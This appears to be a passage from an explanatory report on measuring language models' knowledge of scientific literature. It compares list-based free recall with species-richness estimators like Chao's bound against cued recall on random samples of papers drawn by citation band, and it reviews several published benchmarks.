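The last column is calculated from how often each model gave its most common answers and what share of its valid answers those answers accounted for. It includes repeats and other named results, such as laws and conjectures.

Some rankings changed when the researchers included estimates of unseen theorems. GPT-3.5 had listed more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had the higher estimated total. Li and colleagues find this plausible because GPT-4o learned from more text.

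### Knowledge or variety?

Other rows are much harder to believe. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 120 theorems, while a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters listed 1,035. The Llama model's total is still more than six times as high after adding the estimated number of unseen theorems.

Claude may have received fewer queries than reported. Li and colleagues report 30,000 queries for theorems and 3,000 for diseases for each model. But Claude named the theorems of Pythagoras, Fermat and Gödel 4,994 times each, and its most common theorem 5,008 times. The simplest explanation is that it wrote about 5,000 lists and put these theorems in nearly all of them. Its most common diseases appeared 1,086 to 1,088 times, which suggests it wrote about 1,100 lists of diseases rather than the reported 3,000.

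The number of questions can't explain the whole pattern, though. DeepSeek V3 gave about 570,000 valid answers but named only 148 theorems, while Mistral 7B named 753 in about 17,000. DeepSeek V3 mentioned Pythagoras' theorem 29,999 times in 30,000 lists, so it was writing much the same list each time. A model that wrote an identical list every time would name no theorem only once, and the estimate of unseen theorems would be zero, however many it had learned.

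The same researchers also tried the method on a question with no right answers. They asked each model 1,000 times what job a language model might dream of having, and grouped similar replies. Llama 3 3B gave 770 different jobs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 133, DeepSeek V3 seven and Gemini 1.5 Flash three. These numbers can only reflect variety, and the two models that named the fewest jobs also listed few theorems. But variety also depends on the question. When asked for possible uses of language models, Claude gave 696 different answers, more than any other model.

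A tester who counted papers this way would have the same problem. Developers may train a model to answer consistently, and it would then appear to know fewer papers than a model that answers more randomly.

### How far can the formula look ahead?

Li and colleagues tested their extrapolation by using half, a third or a quarter of each model's answers to predict how many new theorems the rest would contain. The predictions closely matched the true numbers, but this tests t only up to 3. The published totals use t = 100, which for theorems means predicting the results of three million further queries.

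There is little mathematical support for predicting so far ahead. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that reliable prediction is possible only up to a t proportional to the logarithm of the sample size, n. Apart from a constant factor, their guarantee limits the squared error to n^(−1/t), compared with 0.25 for always guessing the midpoint. With 30,000 observations and t = 100, the limit is about 0.9, which is too high to be useful. This is a worst-case result, so the error on real data may be smaller.

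Li and colleagues chose t = 100 because their estimates stopped growing at around t = 80. However, the formula's estimates level off whatever the data, so this isn't evidence that a model could list no more theorems. With k = 8, the multipliers for theorems seen one, two, three and four times approach 8, −28, 56 and −70 as t increases.

These multipliers also make the estimate fragile. At t = 100, each theorem that appeared three times adds about 52 to the estimate, and each one that appeared four times subtracts about 65. If one theorem in Claude's lists had appeared four times instead of three, the estimate would have dropped by about 118, more than the 81 theorems that Claude supposedly left out. GPT-4o's estimated lead over GPT-3.5 is only 125 theorems, so two such changes would reverse it. The changes in ranking are therefore weak evidence.

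Chao's bound is steadier because it uses only the items seen once or twice and doesn't predict a particular number of future lists. But *Estimating T-cell repertoire diversity* reports that estimates from the list version of the bound varied with sample size on real data about a virus and microbes. Chao and Colwell warn that lower bounds can't be compared accurately between groups if the rare items differ widely in how often they appear. They recommend comparing samples of equal size or equal completeness. A tester could compare how many distinct papers each model names in the same number of lists, although a model whose lists vary more would still have an advantage.

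### Are the lists independent?

The formulas only work if each list is independent of the others, so the tester should start a new conversation every time. If the model can see its earlier lists, it may copy them or avoid repeating them. Copying would make the estimate too low, and avoiding repeats would make it too high.

The bound doesn't require references within a list to be independent, because it uses only the average numbers of papers seen once and twice. If listing one paper on the Red Sea makes another more likely, those averages still follow from each paper's own chance of appearing. The confidence interval is less reliable in that case, because papers that appear together provide less information than the same number of unrelated papers.

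A model may also repeat an item within a list, even if the prompt asks for no repeats. GPT-3.5 named Pythagoras' theorem 32,631 times in 30,000 lists, so some lists must have included it more than once. For the list version of Chao's bound, the tester should count each paper at most once per list.

The prompt, the model and the temperature also have to stay the same. Suppose a tester uses one prompt for five lists and another for five more, and each paper can appear under only one of them. There are then only 10 pairs of lists in which a given paper could appear in both, instead of 45. Fewer papers appear twice, and for rarely listed papers the supposed lower bound comes out about 12% too high. An unannounced update to the model halfway through could have the same effect. The tester can safely use several prompts by picking one at random for each list, and the estimate then applies to that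 mixture of prompts.

### The least reliable references matter most

The estimate depends heavily on papers seen once, and a reference that a model gives only once is also the most likely to be unreal. Small checking errors can therefore have large effects. If the correct counts in the example are 20 papers seen once and 8 seen twice, a few mistakes would change the bound as follows:

| Checking error | Seen once | Seen twice | Unseen papers, at least |
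|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 8 | 22.5 |
| Five fabricated references pass as real | 25 | 8 | 35.2 |
| One paper seen twice counts as two because its title varies | 22 | 7 | 31.1 |
| Ten real papers seen once fail a strict title match | 10 | 8 | 5.6 |

Biologists have the same difficulty with DNA sequencing, where a reading error can look like a new species. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (Chiu and Chao, 2016) examined viral DNA from pig faeces that seemed to contain 8,833 types, 8,025 of them seen only once. Chao's bound gave a total of 62,057. Chiu and Chao then discarded the count of types seen once and estimated it from the numbers seen two, three and four times. This gave 2,831 instead of 8,025, and the estimated total fell to 10,261.

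The correction needs far more data than ten lists provide. Suppose four papers in our example appear in three lists. If one paper appears in four lists, Chiu and Chao's formula estimates that about 5 papers should have appeared once, but if three papers do, the estimate is 16.

In their simulations, the number of genuine species seen only once eventually falls as the sample grows, because the survey finds them again, while the number of false species seen only once keeps rising. As a more practical check, a tester could plot the number of papers seen only once after 10, 20, 50 and 100 lists. If that number never starts to fall, either it includes fabricated references or the model still has many more papers to list, and someone should check the papers seen only once by hand.

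KnowSum's checks also accept some wrong answers. Mistral 7B's most common accepted answers included "List of Theorems", which appeared 574 times, and the single word "Theorem", which appeared 279 times. Such frequent answers hardly affect the estimate of unseen items, but they show that a matching entry doesn't prove an answer is a theorem. Counting only fully correct references would give an estimate of how many papers the model can sometimes cite without a mistake in response to the prompt.

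### What does the total refer to?

Even with perfect checking, the estimated total describes only what a model can produce with a particular prompt at a particular temperature. The estimates generally rose when Li and colleagues gave clearer instructions, asked for more theorems at a time or raised the temperature, even though the models themselves hadn't changed.

A different way of asking can produce far more. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2025) describes a recursive method that takes the subjects of new questions from the model's earlier answers. With this method, GPT-4o-mini produced 101 million statements about 2.9 million people, places and other things. Repeating a single request would not produce that many. Some of the statements are false, so the total isn't a count of what the model knows.

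The total also doesn't include everything stored in the weights, since a model can give the right answer a high probability without writing it. If the topic in our example had 1,000 papers, the estimated 62.5 that the model can list would be about 6% of them. The model might still cite many of the rest correctly if given their titles.

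## What does asking about randomly chosen papers show?

A model may be able to cite papers it never lists, however many times it is asked for a list. A tester can check this with cued recall, which means drawing papers at random from an index and asking the model about each one. Because the draw is random, the model's preference for famous papers doesn't affect which ones are tested.

### Drawing the sample

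In the invented example of the weighted list, weighting could only place the model's average knowledge between 29% and 79%, because the model listed none of the less-cited half of the 20,000 papers. A tester who chose the papers would work as follows:

1. Remove index records that aren't papers, such as corrections and editorials.
2. Sort the papers into citation bands and draw 200 at random from each band.
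3. Ask about each paper in a new conversation with search switched off, giving the title and requesting the authors, year and journal.
4. Score every answer by the same rule and calculate the accuracy for each band.
5. Multiply each band's accuracy by its share of the target set and add up the results.

The results might look like this (the figures are again invented):

| Citation band | Share of the target set | Correct out of 200 | Standard error |
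|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10% | 160 (80%) | 2.8 points |
| Middle | 40% | 40 (20%) | 2.8 points |
| Bottom | 50% | 10 (5%) | 1.5 points |

Average knowledge is then 0.1 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 18.5%.

The standard error of a band's accuracy p, measured on n papers, is √(p(1 − p)/n). It is largest when p is 50%, and with 200 papers it is then √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 points. Halving that error would take 800 papers. To get the standard error of the average, the tester multiplies each band's standard error by the band's share, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. Here that gives 1.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 21%.

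A simple random sample of 600 papers would estimate the average almost as precisely, with a standard error of 1.6 points. But it would include only about 60 papers from the top band, too few to learn much about the papers people most often ask for.

### Results without search

The largest test of this kind is in Thelwall's *Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?* Thelwall gave ChatGPT 4o-mini the titles and abstracts of about 64,000 articles from 2021 and asked it to guess the journal, the year, the first author's affiliation and the number of citations. The articles included roughly the 1,000 most cited of the year, 1,000 uncited ones, and the articles from eight large journals, so they were not a random sample of the literature. Thelwall also tested ChatGPT 4.1 and five open-weight models on the most cited and uncited articles.

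| | 4o-mini: journal | 4o-mini: year | 4.1: journal | 4.1: year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most cited articles | 32.6% | 48.4% | 56.8% | 57.0% |
| Uncited articles | 2.7% | 29.8% | 6.4% | 21.5% |

4o-mini's results for more ordinary articles were closer to its results for the uncited ones. In six of the eight journals, it named the right journal for 0.3–6.2% of articles. The exceptions were *Nature Communications* (18.4%) and *Physical Review B* (41.7%). Citations mattered less within a single journal than the table suggests. In the *Chemical Engineering Journal*, for example, 4o-mini did worse on the more cited articles, and it assigned one with 448 citations to the wrong journal and year.

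Newer models can do much better on prominent papers. In *EconCausal* (2025), Lee, Yun and colleagues sampled 68 papers by year and field from eight leading economics and finance journals. They described the papers' findings to 19 models and asked them to identify each source without tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all three requested parts of the reference right for 77.9% of the papers, Claude Opus 4.6 for 26.5% and GPT-5.2 for 7.4%. The seven open models averaged 0.6%.

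With 68 papers, the standard error for Gemini 3.1 Pro is about 5 points, so these gaps are too large to be due to chance. They are also far wider than the gaps between the best models in Smith and colleagues' free-recall test, which scored between 0.76 and 0.85. The models and subjects differ, but we would expect this if asking for lists of ten references understates the differences between models that score near the maximum. Claude Opus 4.6 also gave fully correct references for 54.6% of the biomedical passages, where it could name any real paper, which is about twice its rate here.

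Success rates can be close to zero for obscure papers. Turnstile Labs' *MARS* draws mathematics papers at random from arXiv, extracts theorems from them, and has a language model write queries that a mathematician might type when looking for each theorem. In over 100 trials without web search, GPT-5 apparently never named the source paper among its five suggestions. (The published wording is ambiguous, but it introduces the result as evidence of how hard the task is.) Zero successes in 100 independent trials would put the true rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence, but these trials probably weren't independent, since several theorems came from each paper.

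Some of these failures may be due to broad queries rather than missing knowledge. The queries range from a precise statement of the theorem to a phrase such as "nonlinear approximation theory, positive linear operators", which fits many papers. GPT-5 could have suggested five relevant papers and still scored zero.

A random sample can also stop being random if the tester then removes the easier items. For *CiteME*, Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2024) collected 254 excerpts from machine-learning papers, each citing a single work, and asked models to name that work. They first removed the 124 excerpts for which GPT-4o could name the work from memory in five attempts. On the remaining 130, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus scored 4.2–18.5% without search. These scores are useful for comparing later systems on hard excerpts, but they understate how well the two models would have done on all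 254, because the removed excerpts were probably easier for them too.

### Results with search

When a model can search, the same design measures something else. The three models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested with web search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) used it for 97.4% of their entries, which they wrote in BibTeX, a standard format for references. The 931 papers came from 40 journals and conferences in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing:

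| Papers | Fields correct | Entries fully correct, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 60–68% |
| Least cited quarter, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 43–50% |
| Published in 2025–2026 | 65.0% | 23–39% |

The three models were within two points of each other on the most cited papers. On the recent ones, Gemini 3 Flash got 83.4% of fields right and the others got 55–57%.

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. That may be right, but new and obscure papers are also harder to find by searching, because search engines take time to index new papers and obscure papers have fewer web pages about them. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether a model had copied a field from a search result or produced it from memory.

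GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 entries and got 85.1% of their fields right. GPT-5 decided when to skip, and 48 of the 49 papers were from the most cited group, so this figure isn't an estimate of what it knows without search. The benchmark also can't be used to calculate an average for any research area, because it leaves out most papers with a middling number of citations.

Giving a correct reference from a vague description is harder than from a title, even with search. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, sampled 104 computer science papers from the index DBLP and described them as a forgetful colleague might, for example as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned a perfect entry for 28.2% of them using web search, and for 82.7% when it could search DBLP and export the records directly. Because the model could search in both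 cases, neither figure measures what it remembers.

### Choosing a cue

Suppose the sample includes the coral paper by Marsh, Okafor and Lindqvist. The tester could give its title, "Warm nights and symbiont loss in reef corals", and ask for the authors, year and journal. A title identifies a paper almost uniquely and is easy to take from an index. It also reveals the subject and often the period, so a model can guess some of the answers.

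The score should exclude any information given in the prompt. In the BibTeX test, the prompt contained the first author's name, and the default rule checked only that author's surname. The 91.1% accuracy for authors therefore mostly measures whether the models found the right paper and copied a name correctly.

A description, such as "a study linking warm nights to the loss of algae from corals", tests whether the model can identify the paper. This is closer to what users need, but the description may fit several papers. In Szeider's test, 15–19% of answers were for the wrong paper, whichever search method the model used. Szeider attributes this to ambiguous descriptions. A tester can check for ambiguity by having an expert with access to the index try to identify each paper from its description.

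The level of detail in the question also matters. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Scientific Paper Search* (2026), which tested models with search, gave every model the same three queries for each of 70 papers, ranging from a plain description of the topic to a combination of distinctive technical clues. A memory test could do the same to see how much detail each model needs to recall a paper.

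Asking a model to name a paper from an identifier such as a DOI tests rote memory. Most people who know a paper well couldn't do this, so failure is weak evidence that a model doesn't know the research. Some identifiers also contain clues, such as DOIs for *Physical Review B*, which include an abbreviation of the journal's name.

Even a small addition to the cue can raise scores a lot. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the answer to general-knowledge questions. On one set of trivia questions, accuracy rose by 4 points for Llama 3.1 70B, which already got 91% right, and by 30 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Part of such a gain may come from the cue helping the model recall the answer, and part from having fewer answers to choose from. Scores from different cues therefore shouldn't be pooled or compared as though they measured the same thing.

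Asking the model whether it knows a paper is no substitute for testing what it can recall. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) found that GPT-5.5 recognized many of the machine-learning papers in their test but couldn't reproduce abstracts from titles. When they allowed for its tendency to answer "accept", the acceptance decisions it claimed to remember were no more accurate than chance.

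### How much could a model guess?

The simplest baseline is the score from always giving the most common answer. If 9% of the sampled papers date from 2021, a model that always answers "2021" gets 9% of years right. But models differ in which answers they give most often, so a better baseline is the score after shuffling the model's answers among the papers. For example, suppose 20% of the papers date from 2020 and 10% from 2015. If a model answers 2020 for half of the papers and 2015 for the other half, its shuffled answers would be right 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15% of the time on average.

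In Thelwall's shuffling test for affiliations, ChatGPT 4o-mini's accuracy on the most cited articles fell from 13.6% to 1.2%, so the model wasn't just naming famous universities.

Shuffling can't help with the years in that study, because all the articles date from 2021 and the score is just how often the model answers "2021". This may be why ChatGPT 4.1 did worse than 4o-mini on the years of uncited articles, although it named more of their journals. A sample spread over many years avoids the problem.

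Models' tendency to name certain journals also affects the journal scores. ChatGPT 4o-mini named *Nature Communications* more than any other journal for articles published there, but it also often named that journal for articles published elsewhere. In the test by Lee and colleagues, weaker models named the right journal for up to 25% of papers but rarely got the whole reference right. The sample included only eight journals, so picking one at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

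Shuffling answers across the whole sample corrects for a model's general habits but not for guesses based on topic. A model may infer from the title that a paper on semiconductors probably didn't appear in a psychology journal. To estimate the effect of such guesses, the tester can shuffle answers only among papers on the same subject, or train a simple program on other papers to predict journal and year from the title. The program's accuracy shows roughly how well the title alone predicts them.

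Papers published after the model's training data ended provide another check, because the model can't remember them. *Priced Guidance* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the titles of 849 popular AI papers and asked for each paper's problem, method and findings, which another model scored. Recall was high for papers published up to November 2025 and fell sharply for later ones. If later titles are about as informative as earlier ones, most of the earlier success came from memory. This check works for journals and authors, but less well for years, since a model will rarely guess a year later than its training data.

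In a multiple-choice test, the tester knows the guessing rate in advance. In *LLM-Metrics*, Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026) asked 17 open models about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers, most of them sampled at random within citation bands. Each question had four or five options, so random guesses would be right 20–25% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B got 32.3% right for uncited papers and 41.9% for papers with at least 500 citations.

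Those scores look barely better than chance partly because the model declined to answer about a third of the questions. When it did answer, it was right about 49% of the time for uncited papers and 60% for the most cited ones. However, Shen and colleagues' example of a title question includes the title, so some correct answers may not have required memory.

### What a cued test leaves out

A correct answer to a question about a paper doesn't show that the model would mention the paper on its own. Someone who asks for ten papers on coral bleaching isn't helped by a paper that the model can cite only after seeing its title.

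Calderon and colleagues found that models often can't recall facts they have stored, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model has stored nothing about the paper. The cued score estimates only what the model can cite in response to that cue, and another cue might produce more.

A random sample of papers can be no better than the index it is drawn from. Rao and Callison-Burch had to discard 66 of their first 997 records, including corrections, news items and whole volumes of conference proceedings. In quantum computing, they discarded 29 of 250. They also couldn't find enough little-cited papers from one AI conference because OpenAlex covers it poorly. If an index lacks most obscure papers, a random sample from it will probably overstate how much of the literature a model knows.

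Most papers have few citations, so a random sample is mostly papers that hardly anyone would ask about. In the invented example, half the weight goes to the bottom band, where the model gets 5% right. A student choosing a model may care only about its 80% accuracy in the top band. If the tester publishes the accuracy for each band, readers can weight the bands to suit their purpose.

### Testing one model both ways

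A tester could use both free and cued recall to test the same model on the same papers. Naser came close by asking models both to list papers from memory and to choose from a supplied set, but choosing from a set doesn't test what a model remembers about each paper. No published study appears to have combined free recall with cued questions about a random sample of the same papers.

The closest thing to a test on randomly chosen papers is a small experiment in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026). Zyskind took 40 research questions that published papers had answered and asked models to name the paper that answered each one, without search. GPT-6-Astra named 26 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 named 28. In a separate conversation, Zyskind gave the models only loosely related papers and asked whether each question had already been studied.

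GPT-6-Astra could name the paper for 26 questions, but it plainly said that the question had been studied in only 62% of those cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could name the paper for 28 questions and plainly said so in 89% of them. So a model that can name a paper when asked directly may still fail to use it. These percentages don't measure free recall, though, because a model could know about the earlier work and still hedge about whether that work settled the question.

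A full test would need four sets of results:

- **Lists:** many lists of ten from separate conversations, with search off.
- **A random sample:** 200 papers from each citation band, with titles as cues.
- **The listed papers:** the same cued questions about every real paper in the lists.
- **Controls:** cued questions about papers published after the training data ended.

The tester should score cued questions and lists in the same way, on authors, year and venue only, because a cued question gives the model the title, which it has to produce itself in a list. A listed reference that matches no paper counts as wrong.

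In the invented example, 150 of the 200 listed references were correct, or 75%, while the random sample puts average knowledge at 18.5%. The bands help explain the gap of 56.5 points. The lists contained 150 papers from the top band, 30 from the middle band and 20 fabricated references. If the real papers had been typical of their bands, the model would have got 150 × 80% + 30 × 20% = 126 right, or 63%. The model's tendency to list highly cited papers therefore accounts for 44.5 points. The other 12 points suggest that it also tended to list the papers in each band on which it is most accurate, which the cued questions about the listed papers could confirm.

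The lists revealed little of what the model knew. An average of 18.5% means that the model could correctly cite about 3,700 of the 20,000 papers when given their titles, but the lists contained at most 150 of those 3,700.

A model can also do better on randomly chosen papers than on its own lists. If its lists were 30% accurate but it could cite 60% of randomly chosen papers from their titles, it would have plenty of knowledge that it failed to use when choosing what to list. It might be inventing papers instead of recalling real ones, or having trouble with long lists. A user could then get better references from it by supplying titles from a search engine than by asking for a list.

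Equal scores are harder to interpret. A model that knows nearly everything would score high on both tests, while a model whose choice of papers is unrelated to what it knows would get the same middling score on both. The level of the scores would distinguish these cases.
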